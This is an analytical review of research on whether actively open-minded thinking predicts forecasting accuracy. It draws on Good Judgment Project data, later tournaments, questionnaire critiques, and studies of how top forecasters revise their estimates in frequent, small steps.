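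People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) looked more often and did better on both tasks. The links between AOT and accuracy were modest, at about 0.18 for picking the right type and 0.28 for the ranges. None of the other three traits predicted accuracy, and neither did a test of resisting quick wrong answers, which correlated at 0.30 with AOT. Once the researchers controlled for the number of looks, AOT no longer predicted the choice of type and predicted the ranges less well, so open-minded people apparently did better mainly because they kept looking. Age explained more of the difference in looking than AOT did.

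In the second study, instead of letting people choose how often to look at the objects, the researchers randomly assigned 220 people to see them two, five or eight times. Those who saw them twice picked the right type 61% of the time, and the other two groups about 71%, so looking more caused better answers, at least up to five looks. But AOT no longer predicted how well people did on either the choice of type or the ranges. Chance could explain this for the choice of type, because a study of 220 people would miss a correlation of 0.18 about one time in four. It is a less likely explanation for the ranges, where the first study had found a stronger link.

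Haran and colleagues' third study was closer to real forecasting. They asked 200 people to predict the winners of ten American football games from one week of an unnamed past season, with small prizes for accuracy. For each game, participants could request up to ten facts, such as the teams' records and injuries. On average, they requested two facts per game, picked 5.65 winners correctly, and were about 71% confident. Again, AOT was the only one of the four traits that predicted how many facts people gathered.

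The team with the worse record won four of the ten games. In the other six, people who gathered more facts were more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), and so were people with high AOT scores. In the four upsets, people who gathered more facts were less accurate (−0.50). People with high AOT scores also tended to be less accurate, although that link fell just short of statistical significance. Haran and colleagues present this as a drawback of relying on evidence that is usually right. That is reasonable, but forecasters cannot know beforehand which games will be upsets, so the fair test is accuracy over all ten games. The researchers do not report whether AOT predicted it.

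These studies also tested only half of Baron's theory, which covers both how much people search and whether they treat their favourite answer fairly. The studies tested search, but the participants had no favourite answer. Nobody starts with a strong view of how many balls are on a screen, and the football teams were playing in a season that nobody could identify. Haran and colleagues make the same point about their second study. They leave it to later research to find out whether people with high AOT scores also give more weight to evidence against their existing beliefs, which is the question that matters most for attachment.

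### Approving of open-mindedness and practising it

The seven AOT statements are about what people should do, what shows weakness or good character, and what is the best guide to decisions. None is about what the respondent does, so someone could agree that people should revise their beliefs without revising their own.

Baron writes that he designed the short form to assess beliefs about good thinking, and an inventory of research scales lists it as *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, likewise describe such questionnaires as measures of how far people endorse certain standards. The eight-item scale in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) concerns whether beliefs or opinions *ought* to change with evidence.

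Baron defends his short scale by arguing that standards influence behaviour. People who think it is good to consider the other side are more likely to try, and the scale predicts results on tasks that don't mention open-mindedness, such as the one with the scattered objects. Stanovich and Toplak have broader evidence from their 20-part test of rational thinking, which covers skills such as reasoning about probabilities and avoiding overconfidence. Scores on a 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 parts, and for 17 of them the scores improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. These results would be unlikely if the questionnaire recorded only polite agreement.

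AOT scores have failed to predict myside bias, the error that Baron's theory is most concerned with. Stanovich and Toplak review studies in which people produced or judged arguments about issues they cared about. Most people favoured their own side, and those with high AOT scores did so as much as anyone else. In one study, liberals and conservatives with high scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores, although a later study did not reproduce this. Stanovich and Toplak, who have spent much of their careers on these scales, call the failure "very troubling".

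They suspect that the explanation lies in the kind of belief. Anyone can check whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget. But whether Americans spend too much on it depends partly on values, and people defend their answers with emotion and pride. AOT scales predict how well people set aside ordinary factual beliefs when a task requires it, but not how well they set aside convictions. Baron takes a similar view. Stanovich and Toplak quote him as writing that people may hold to the standards in most areas but "have gaps when they are strongly committed to a particular view".

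If this is right, the scale should work better for forecasting tournaments than for political arguments. Few people have convictions about whether 20 people in China will catch bird flu by December. But some factual questions do involve convictions. A forecaster who loathes a government may find it hard to give it a 90% chance of surviving the year, even if they have a high AOT score.

Stanovich and Toplak go further and doubt that myside bias is a trait at all. People who are strongly biased on one issue are not especially likely to be biased on another, but some beliefs reliably provoke more bias than others. This fits Tetlock and Gardner's Jenga tower analogy and their example of Jean-Pierre, who revises his beliefs easily except in his own specialty. A single score for a person's open-mindedness averages over the beliefs they revise easily and the few they don't.

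### Can people see their own attachment?

Even a sincere answer may be mistaken. Respondents rating the statement that people should revise their beliefs have to think of an example themselves. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that many people think of something harmless, such as which cola tastes better, and agree at once. They might hesitate if the statement mentioned their vote in the last presidential election. The vague wording does nothing to counter what psychologists call the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see biases in others but not in themselves.

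Religious people are more likely to think of their faith when they read the word "belief", and faith is much harder to revise than an everyday preference. Studies with short AOT scales found correlations as strong as −0.70 between open-mindedness and religious attitudes, while Stanovich's group usually found correlations between −0.25 and −0.40 with longer scales. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they didn't think of this problem when they wrote the items, perhaps because everyone involved was secular. Four of GJP's seven statements contain the word "beliefs", so religious volunteers may have scored lower than their forecasting habits warranted.

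Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item scale that avoids the word "belief", and they put its reliability at 0.84. Some of the improvement over GJP's seven-item scale comes from having more items. The new scale also includes the statement that certain opinions are too important to abandon however good the case against them, which comes closer to measuring attachment than anything GJP used. Stanovich's group first added statements of this kind in 1999, to find out how far people treat their beliefs as part of themselves. Going by the new scale's labels, only two of GJP's seven statements concern this attachment, one about sticking to one's beliefs against the evidence and the other about letting oneself be convinced by an opposing argument.

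*Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?*, a survey with an unrelated purpose, found a reliability of only 0.61 for the seven-item version. The answers fitted a single underlying trait only after the researchers dropped two statements, one about considering evidence against one's beliefs and one about revising beliefs in response to evidence. These are the plainest expressions of open-mindedness in the scale. Perhaps almost everyone agrees with them, so they do little to tell people apart.

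Scales of intellectual humility, which measure how far people recognise that their views may be wrong, seem to measure much the same thing as AOT questionnaires. *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (2024) found that AOT was associated with two parts of a humility scale, openness to revising one's viewpoint and a lack of intellectual overconfidence. Humility scales are not always more reliable than AOT scales. In *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* (2021), the six open-mindedness items from one humility scale had a reliability of only 0.53, on an index similar to alpha. Poor self-knowledge is also an especially serious problem for humility scales, because overconfident people are the least likely to report that they are overconfident.

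Stanovich and Toplak conclude that researchers should take a specific belief that someone holds, present evidence against it, and see what the person does. Tetlock came close to this when he compared how much his experts changed their confidence with how much their own odds implied they should. GJP's records of revised forecasts and written reasons allow related measures. Psychologists are also trying out new tests of behaviour, such as the one in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), in which people argue for a position they reject and judges try to tell their arguments from those of true believers. People can't pass this test merely by approving of open-mindedness, but a skilled debater could pass it by understanding opponents well, without being at all inclined to agree with them.

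## How much more accurate are open-minded forecasters?

Open-minded forecasters are more accurate, but only slightly. Most of the evidence comes from GJP's first two seasons. Mellers and colleagues expected open, flexible thinkers to do better because they should be more careful when applying a favourite theory to real events. They tested this on the 743 volunteers who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions. The study covered more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions.

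The researchers had data on each person's traits, circumstances and behaviour. Tests and questionnaires had measured their traits before each season. GJP had randomly assigned some people to teams and some to training in probability. The website recorded their behaviour, including how many forecasts they entered on each question and how long they looked at it before answering.

### The correlations

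The table gives the correlation of each trait and behaviour with the standardized Brier score. Negative numbers indicate greater accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score | Variation in accuracy it accounts for | How often it picks the better of two forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) | −0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| Need for closure | 0.03 | 0.1% | 51% |
| Calling oneself a hedgehog | 0.09 | 1% | 53% |
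| Raven's matrices (visual pattern-finding) | −0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | −0.15 | 2% | 55% |
| Political knowledge, first season | −0.18 | 3% | 56% |
| Political knowledge, second season | −0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| Forecasts entered per question (updating) | −0.49 | 24% | 66% |

The last column shows how often, in a randomly chosen pair of volunteers, the one with the higher score would be the more accurate forecaster. For need for closure and the hedgehog question, it shows how often the one with the lower score would be. These figures assume that scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve. The formula is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the absolute value of the correlation.

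The bell curve only approximates the distribution of AOT scores, because many volunteers scored close to the maximum of 7. But the result would have to change a lot for the questionnaire to be much use in choosing between two people. Even the time volunteers spent on the Raven's test predicted their accuracy slightly better than AOT did, with a correlation of −0.12.

Mellers and colleagues report that AOT was the only one of the three open-mindedness measures with a statistically significant link to accuracy, which makes the measures look more different than they were. With 743 people, any correlation beyond about 0.07 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level, so the 0.09 for hedgehogs should be too. It is almost the same size as the AOT correlation and in the expected direction, with hedgehogs doing worse. Only need for closure had no visible relationship with accuracy.

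The two knowledge tests correlate at 0.59. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives this number as the correlation between political knowledge and accuracy, which is why the sentence seems to contradict the table.

### What a correlation of −0.10 means

The standard deviation was 0.6 points for AOT scores and 0.29 for standardized Brier scores. A correlation of −0.10 therefore means that a volunteer who scored 0.6 points higher on AOT tended to have a Brier score about 0.03 better. The predicted difference in accuracy between the lowest AOT score (4) and the highest (7) is about 0.15, less than a third of the lasting gap of 0.54 between the best and worst early forecasters.

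The correlation would probably have been larger with a better questionnaire. Researchers estimate the larger value by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The reliability was 0.65 for AOT and 0.88 for accuracy, which gives 0.10 / √(0.65 × 0.88) = 0.13. A correlation of that size would account for a little under 2% of the variation in accuracy, and the recruiter would win 54% of the bets. This is an estimate of how much the trait matters, though, and a recruiter who uses the real seven-item scale still wins 53%.

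Sampling error adds more uncertainty. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around −0.10 runs from about −0.03 to −0.17. The link is probably real, but it might be very weak or nearly as strong as the link with political knowledge.

If GJP had chosen its elite 2% by AOT scores instead of accuracy, the average member would have been about a quarter of a standard deviation more accurate than the average volunteer, or more accurate than roughly 60% of volunteers. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying that by the 0.10 correlation between AOT scores and accuracy gives 0.24. If GJP had chosen by the Raven's test, the average member would have been more accurate than about 71% of volunteers.

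### Were the volunteers too similar?

A trait can matter a great deal for accuracy and still correlate weakly with it if everyone in the sample has a lot of that trait. Psychologists call this restriction of range. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate it with a tournament that admits only people with IQs above 140, where IQ would probably correlate weakly with accuracy.

Similarly, the GJP volunteers scored high on open-mindedness, averaging 5.91 out of 7. If scores in another population were spread twice as widely, and each extra point went with the same gain in accuracy, the correlation there would be about −0.20. The doubling is only an illustration, but the −0.10 correlation may understate how much open-mindedness matters among people who would never join a forecasting tournament.

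GJP's numeracy test supports this possibility. Its three questions were so easy that 93%, 92% and 86% of volunteers answered them correctly, and its correlation with accuracy was only −0.09. In a later tournament, researchers used the harder Berlin numeracy test and found correlations of −0.15 and −0.28. A questionnaire that open-minded people found harder to agree with might likewise separate them better. The Raven's test did not have this problem in GJP, since volunteers' scores ran from 0 to the maximum of 12, so the comparison between AOT and intelligence is somewhat biased against AOT.

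However, if restriction of range were weakening the correlation between actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and accuracy, the correlation should be stronger in less select samples, but it was not stronger in the later tournament.

### Open-mindedness beside intelligence and knowledge

Open-minded volunteers also did slightly better on the other tests. AOT scores had correlations of 0.08 to 0.22 with the reasoning tests, and of 0.13 and 0.12 with the two political knowledge tests. Part of the link between AOT and accuracy could therefore come from open-minded people being a little more intelligent and better informed.

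Mellers and colleagues checked this with a multiple regression, which estimates how accuracy changes with one variable when the others stay the same. The regression included intelligence, political knowledge, AOT, training and teamwork. Together, these variables had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy. Intelligence (−0.18) and political knowledge (−0.15) remained statistically significant predictors, but AOT did not.

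AOT adds little in a simpler version of the calculation that includes only the Raven's test, the second knowledge test and AOT. The published correlations between these measures imply that AOT's −0.10 shrinks to about −0.06 when the two tests are held constant. The two tests together account for 8.6% of the variation in accuracy, and adding AOT raises this to 8.9%.

The researchers also fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together that allows one variable to affect accuracy through another. Intelligence, for example, could help people directly, by making their judgements better, and indirectly, by leading them to update more often. In the model, intelligence, political knowledge and working in a team had both direct and indirect effects. AOT had only a direct effect, of −0.07 (interval −0.13 to −0.01). The researchers left out an indirect effect of AOT through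 updating, estimated at −0.03, because it was small enough to be due to chance.

AOT is a significant predictor in the model but not in the regression, although both put its effect at about −0.06 or −0.07. The effect is so small that minor differences in method determine whether it is significant. The model also puts AOT at a slight disadvantage to intelligence, because it estimates intelligence from what four tests have in common, which removes some of the noise, but uses the AOT scores as they are.

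When the researchers fitted the model to each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, as it had to, but the other associations remained strong. A person making a first forecast has no earlier one to defend, so if AOT helps even then, some of its benefit must come from something other than weak attachment to old forecasts. It may come from looking for more evidence before answering, which Haran and colleagues found open-minded people do.

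Mellers and colleagues then compared the predictive power of the three kinds of information:

| Information used | Multiple correlation with accuracy | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Traits (intelligence, knowledge, AOT) | 0.31 | 10% |
| Circumstances (team, training) | 0.34 | 12% |
| Behaviour (updating, time on question) | 0.54 | 29% |
| Traits and circumstances | 0.45 | 20% |
| Traits and behaviour | 0.58 | 34% |
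| Circumstances and behaviour | 0.58 | 34% |
| All three | 0.64 | 41% |

Two randomly assigned circumstances predicted accuracy about as well as everything the researchers had measured about people's minds, judging by the multiple correlation, which measures how well several variables together predict an outcome. Adding people's traits to a model that already included their circumstances and behaviour raised the share of variation in accuracy it explained from 34% to 41%, but AOT can account for only a small part of that gain. The figures are somewhat too high because the researchers calculated them on the same data they used to fit the models.

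As Kokotajlo points out, intelligence was not a dominant factor either. Its influence also seemed to fade, as the Raven's test correlated at −0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at only −0.10 on the last 50. This fits Mellers and colleagues' suggestion that practice might make up for differences in ability. They did not publish the same comparison for AOT, so it is unclear whether open-mindedness becomes less or more important as people gain experience.

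### Superforecasters compared with everyone else

Mellers and colleagues left the superforecasters out of the 743, but adding them did not change these results. Another paper by GJP's researchers, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, compares superforecasters with other participants.

According to *psychometrics forecasting*, a set of research notes summarizing GJP's findings, superforecasters were more open-minded than others and had more fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, like those in the Raven's test. Crystallized intelligence is what people have learned, and GJP's knowledge tests measured part of it.

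Superforecasters also showed more motivation, trying more questions and updating their forecasts more often. They used finer probabilities and were more sensitive to scope, meaning they adjusted their probabilities appropriately when a question covered a longer period or a larger event. Someone who gives a coup the same probability over three months as over a year is insensitive to scope. Superforecasters also had a better working environment. The Association for Psychological Science notes that members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask their teammates questions.

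Open-mindedness is on this list because superforecasters scored higher on average, but the difference may be small. The correlation among the ordinary volunteers predicts how large it should be. If AOT correlates at −0.10 with the Brier score, people in the most accurate 2% should score about 0.24 standard deviations above the average in AOT, or 6.06 instead of 5.91 on the seven-point scale. That is a difference of about one point on one of the seven statements, such as answering "7" instead of "6" to the statement that people should revise their beliefs. On the Raven's test, the same calculation predicts a difference of between one and two puzzles out of 12.

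By the same arithmetic, the list is of little help in finding superforecasters. Imagine 1,000 volunteers, of whom 20 will turn out to be in the top 2%. If an organiser keeps the 200 with the highest AOT scores, that group should contain five or six of the 20, compared with four in a random 200. The typical superforecaster can reasonably be called open-minded, but most open-minded people are not superforecasters, and most superforecasters will not be among the most open-minded volunteers.

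### Did later tournaments find the same thing?

In 2017 IARPA began a second contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which research teams tried to combine human judgement with computer models. One team used it to check which traits identify good forecasters. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, expected that intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge would all predict accuracy, as they had in GJP. They found that intelligence did so consistently.

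Open-mindedness did not. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the figures for both seasons in their later review of research on spotting talented forecasters:

| | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers from the web | 547 paid online workers |
| AOT | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Completing a series of numbers | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Berlin numeracy test | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Political knowledge | −0.11 | −0.10 |

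In the first season, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy as well as the reasoning tests did. In the second, the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. AOT no longer predicted accuracy, while the reasoning tests predicted it about twice as strongly as before. Unreliable accuracy scores cannot explain the change, since accuracy was more consistent in the second season than in the first. Too little variation among the forecasters does not explain it either, because paid workers are probably a more varied group than people who volunteer to forecast world politics for months.

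The questionnaire may be the problem. Atanasov and Himmelstein worry that self-report scales lose their value as they become well known, because people learn which answers make them look good. Online workers who fill in many psychological surveys may have learned this faster than most, or may have answered without much thought. Guessing what the researcher wants to see can't improve anyone's score on a number-series test. This is speculation, but it would explain why the questionnaire worked with enthusiasts and failed with paid workers.

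The average of GJP's result and the two newer ones, weighted by number of people, is about −0.08. This figure is rough because the researchers measured accuracy in different ways.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also reanalyzed GJP's data, this time using all four seasons and only people who had worked alone. Among the 379 with AOT scores, the correlation with accuracy was again −0.10, which one of their tables prints without the minus sign. Many of these people were probably in the earlier study too, so the result is not independent evidence. In a sample this small, chance alone could have produced a correlation of this size about one time in twenty. The correlation with accuracy was stronger for fluid intelligence (−0.27) but no stronger for political knowledge (−0.10).

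Surprisingly, having an advanced degree made no difference to accuracy (0.01), and neither did people's opinion of their own expertise (0.00). People who described themselves as organised and hard-working were even slightly less accurate (0.13).

Atanasov and Himmelstein's review concludes that Tetlock's finding about foxes and hedgehogs did not replicate. In Tetlock's study of experts, fox-like thinking correlated at 0.3 or more with calibration. In GJP, a ten-item questionnaire on the same subject correlated at only 0.08 with the Brier score. But the questionnaire had a reliability of just 0.31, so it measured the trait poorly and would have missed even a fairly important one. The two studies also used different outcomes, since calibration is only one part of the Brier score. These results show only that asking tournament volunteers whether they are foxes does little to predict how well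 they will do.

Popular accounts have been slow to reflect this. The journalist David Epstein wrote in *Range* (2019) that Tetlock and Mellers had picked out a small group of the foxiest forecasters. He planned to edit the sentence after Atanasov and Himmelstein told him that GJP had not selected people this way. Atanasov also asked Twitter users which of four measures was most closely related to accuracy. Of the 30 who replied, 40% chose active open-mindedness, the most common answer. Fewer than 20% chose the correct answer, the size of each forecast revision.

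### Does AOT add anything to past accuracy?

An organiser starting a tournament has no record of anyone's accuracy and has to rely on tests and questionnaires. Himmelstein and colleagues call this the cold start problem. They found that traits are useful at this stage, but that past accuracy becomes the better guide as results come in. In the Good Judgment Project, people's accuracy on one half of their questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half. That accounts for 56% of the variation, compared with 1% for actively open-minded thinking.

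Atanasov and Himmelstein tested whether AOT could still improve predictions when combined with better predictors. They used LASSO regression, which penalizes the weight given to each variable, so a variable gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. They fitted two models without any information about past accuracy and two with it.

AOT got a weight of zero in all four models, as did political knowledge and education. Intelligence got small weights of −0.004 and −0.012 in the models without past accuracy, and zero in the models that included it. In the models without past accuracy, the strongest predictor, with weights of 0.137 and 0.098, was how close a person's first forecast on each question came to the combined forecast of the crowd. This works because the crowd is usually more accurate than its members, so people who agree with it early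 tend to be right. However, it undervalues an accurate person with unusual views.

AOT may still be related to accuracy despite its weight of zero. LASSO is designed to drop weak predictors, and it can easily drop one that accounts for 1% of the variation. The models also included measures of how people updated. If open-mindedness helps by making people update well, AOT scores would add no information once a model includes the updates themselves. But someone who has forecasters' records, or has watched them forecast for a few weeks, learns nothing useful from their AOT scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise anyone looking for open-minded forecasters to pay more attention to how often people update than to how they answer questionnaires.

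### Newer tests of forecasting ability

Researchers have recently moved from questionnaires to tests with right answers. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Merkle, Petrov and colleagues gave 170 people recruited on Facebook many short tests, which produced 20 scores for each person. One test measured denominator neglect, the mistake of preferring 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. Others covered numeracy, vocabulary, reading graphs and updating beliefs using Bayes' rule.

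The participants also made forecasts on 15 questions about economics, politics and entertainment. For each question, they gave a spread of possible values for a changing quantity on a future date, instead of the probability of a single event. Merkle and colleagues combined the test scores into one estimate of ability, which correlated at −0.71 with forecasting error. About eight months later they repeated the study with 1,194 people and 36 questions, and the correlation was −0.67.

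These are very strong correlations for psychological tests. With a correlation of −0.67, the recruiter from earlier would win 73% of the bets. The whole set of tests took about 103 minutes, but a selection that took 17 minutes still had a correlation of −0.61 in the first study. The test of denominator neglect, which takes two or three minutes, had a correlation of more than 0.5 in size on its own.

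In GJP, by contrast, three reasoning tests combined correlated at only −0.22 with accuracy. The two settings differ in ways that favour the newer tests. GJP's volunteers all had degrees, while people recruited on Facebook probably varied much more in ability. GJP's forecasters also had months to read the news, talk to teammates and revise their numbers, so effort could make up for lower ability. Merkle and colleagues' participants all answered the same questions in a survey, and estimating a spread of future values is rather like a numeracy test. The researchers also found that most of their tests are better at distinguishing among weak forecasters than among strong ones. Some of the correlation therefore comes from separating poor forecasters from average ones, which is not much help in finding superforecasters.

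*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, higher than the 0.75 for past accuracy in GJP. Either accuracy is much steadier on the new questions than it was in GJP, or the 75% refers only to the lasting part of accuracy, after removing luck. In both cases, an hour of testing can now provide much of the information about people's accuracy that GJP needed a season of forecasts to collect.

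None of the 20 scores in Merkle and colleagues' study came from an open-mindedness questionnaire, so it cannot show directly whether AOT would add anything to these tests. However, their results suggest how AOT could correlate at −0.10 with forecasting error even if open-mindedness did not improve accuracy. In GJP, AOT correlated at about 0.15 with reasoning ability, a middle value across the different tests. If ability correlates at −0.67 with error, then AOT should correlate with error at 0.15 × −0.67 = −0.10 just because open-minded people are slightly better at reasoning.

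The calculation mixes two different groups of people, and ability mattered less in GJP, where AOT kept an effect of about −0.06 after controlling for the Raven's test and political knowledge. But GJP's reasoning tests were short and imperfect, and better tests might have shrunk this effect further. To settle the matter, a study would need to give the same forecasters both the newer tests and a longer AOT scale, such as Stanovich and Toplak's 13 items.

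## How do top forecasters change their minds?

GJP's website recorded every forecast its volunteers entered, so researchers can study how people revised their beliefs without asking them how open-minded they are. Psychologists have long warned that people revise beliefs badly in two ways. They underreact when they change a belief less than the evidence justifies, often because they start from their old number and don't move far enough from it. They overreact when they change it too much, for example because vivid recent news makes them forget how rarely such events happen. Someone attached to a forecast would probably underreact to evidence against it.

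Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, looked for both errors in four seasons of GJP data. They studied 515 people who worked alone and revised a forecast on at least ten questions. On average, each person attempted 113 of the 481 questions and revised a forecast on 43.

### Three measures of updating

Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020. She starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45%, and finally drops to 9%. Atanasov and colleagues call her second entry a *confirmation* because it repeats her previous number. It is one of four entries, so her confirmation rate is 25%. Her update *frequency* is 3, which includes the first forecast but not the confirmation. Her update *magnitude* is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point changes.

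The average person in the study made 2.0 forecasts per question, a first guess and one revision. Revisions averaged 20 points, and 19% of all entries confirmed an earlier forecast.

Confirmations, in which a forecaster re-enters the same number, capture only part of attachment to a belief. GJP carried each forecast forward until its owner changed it, so re-entering a number had no effect on the score. Ben, who stayed at 90% on the ceasefire whatever the news, would count as a confirmer only if he visited the website and typed in 90% again. Otherwise he would count as an infrequent updater, just like Clara, who forgot about the question. A confirmation can also be the right response when nothing has happened.

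All three habits were very stable. When each person's questions were split into two random halves, update frequency in one half correlated at 0.98 with frequency in the other. The correlation was 0.83 for confirmations and 0.79 for magnitude, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. People who updated often took slightly smaller steps (a correlation of −0.26) and confirmed more often (0.51), probably because they visited the site more. The size of people's steps was almost uncorrelated with how often they confirmed (0.02), so deciding whether to change a number seems to be separate from deciding how far to move it.

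The researchers measured how people updated on a random half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half, and repeated this with 50 different random splits. Using separate halves also kept a single mistake from affecting both measures. If someone gives an unlikely event an 80% chance and later corrects this to 10%, the mistake produces both a bad score and a large revision. Large revisions and inaccuracy would go together on that question even if people who take large steps were no worse at forecasting in general.

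### Accurate forecasters make frequent, small changes

Update magnitude had the strongest link with accuracy. It correlated at 0.45 with the standardized Brier score on the other half of the questions, so people who made larger updates tended to have worse scores. Update frequency correlated at −0.32, so frequent updaters tended to have better scores. Given two random forecasters, picking the one who made smaller updates would identify the more accurate forecaster about 65% of the time, compared with 53% for picking by the questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

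The link with frequency was weaker than the −0.49 Mellers and colleagues found. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the two studies used different seasons and slightly different rules for including people.

Atanasov and colleagues then put all three habits into one regression, along with whether people had received GJP's training. The table shows the regression's predicted Brier score for an untrained forecaster who is average in two of the habits and either "low" or "high" in the third, meaning one standard deviation below or above the average.

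| Habit | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 1.7 (score 0.36) | 2.8 (score 0.33) |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points (0.33) | 20 points (0.36) | 31 points (0.39) |
| Confirmations, as a share of entries | 1% (0.35) | 19% (0.36) | 37% (0.37) |

Forecasters who more often confirmed their forecast by re-entering the old number were slightly less accurate, but only when compared with people who updated equally often and by equal amounts. Without that adjustment, confirmations had almost no correlation with the score (0.04), because people who confirmed a lot also updated a lot, and the two habits cancelled out. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and actively open-minded thinking (AOT). More intelligent forecasters confirmed less, which may be the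 main reason for the link.

The combination of frequent and small changes was best. The researchers divided people at the median for frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and for magnitude (19 points), which gave four groups:

| Updating style | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
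| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Discrimination accounted for most of the gap between the best and worst groups, and it also accounts for most of the advantage of superforecasters, who update in the same style as the best group. After their promotion, the 175 superforecasters in the study averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 for other forecasters. They changed their forecasts by an average of 11 percentage points at a time, compared with 20 for the others.

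The three habits still predicted accuracy when the regression included people's past accuracy, although past accuracy was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.173. The coefficients were −0.037 for frequency, 0.024 for magnitude and 0.020 for confirmations. One passage in the paper gives the magnitude coefficient a minus sign, which would mean that large steps help, but the coefficient is positive in the paper's table and in 97 of the 100 estimates from the random splits.

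### Why small steps are not stubbornness

A forecaster who changes a forecast only slightly may be clinging to the old number or may have seen only weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be to justify a given change. Going from 20% to 25% raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.33, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.33. This means the forecaster is treating the news as a third more likely if the event is coming than if it is not. For a coup forecast, a type of troop movement that happens before 40% of coups and in 30% of quiet periods would justify that change.

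If more news of the same strength keeps arriving, and each piece is independent of the others, the probability rises like this:

| Pieces of news | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 25% | 31% | 37% | 44% | 51% | 82% |

The forecaster goes from thinking the event unlikely to thinking it likely without moving more than about seven points at a time. Going from 20% to 60% in one step would require a single piece of news that is six times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't. When such news appears, a good forecaster should take a large step, as Anna did over the ceasefire.

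Percentage points are only a rough measure of how far someone has changed their mind. Moves from 50% to 55% and from 1% to 6% both count as five points in the study, but the first needs a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the second needs a likelihood ratio of 6.3.

Forecasters who made small updates mostly did so because their forecasts needed less correction. Suppose the right probability is 20% when a question opens and 25% a month later. Someone who started at 20% has to move five points, while someone who started at 60% has to move 35. Both may be equally willing to change their minds, and the second forecaster is right to make a large update after a poor start.

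The data fit this explanation. When Atanasov and colleagues scored only people's first forecast on each question, those whose steps were one standard deviation smaller scored 0.12 better on the standardized scale. For last forecasts, the difference shrank to 0.04, so small steps were mainly a sign of a good first forecast. Similarly, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people whose first forecasts were far from the crowd's combined forecast tended to take large steps later, with a correlation of about 0.6. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but those who updated one standard deviation more often scored 0.18 better on their last forecasts.

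To test whether smaller steps would have helped, the researchers also recalculated people's forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger, then scored the last forecast in each series. The forecaster in the Assad example would have gone from 25% to 39% to 14% with smaller steps, and from 25% to 51% to 4% with larger ones. Assad was still in office in May 2020, so in this case the larger steps would have earned a better score.

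The best forecasters made smaller revisions, but shrinking everyone's revisions made scores up to 4% worse. Advice to make smaller revisions would therefore have hurt the group's scores. Trained forecasters also made slightly smaller revisions, though the Good Judgment Project's training never told them to.

### Do forecasters react too little or too much?

The same simulation showed that people tended to stay slightly too close to their old views. About 65% would have had better last forecasts if they had made larger changes, 25% if they had made smaller ones, and 10% would not have gained from any adjustment the researchers tried. Some of this was luck, because the researchers worked out the best size of change for each person after the outcomes were known. But if people had been changing their forecasts by the right amount on average, about as many should have needed smaller changes as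 larger ones.

People who took small steps were more likely than others to benefit from larger ones, so they may have been a little stubborn. But making everyone's revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3% on average, and by 0.7% among people who took small steps. Someone who should move from 20% to 30% but stops at 29% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0002. The difference between the two groups was far larger. The last forecasts of people who took small steps had an average Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

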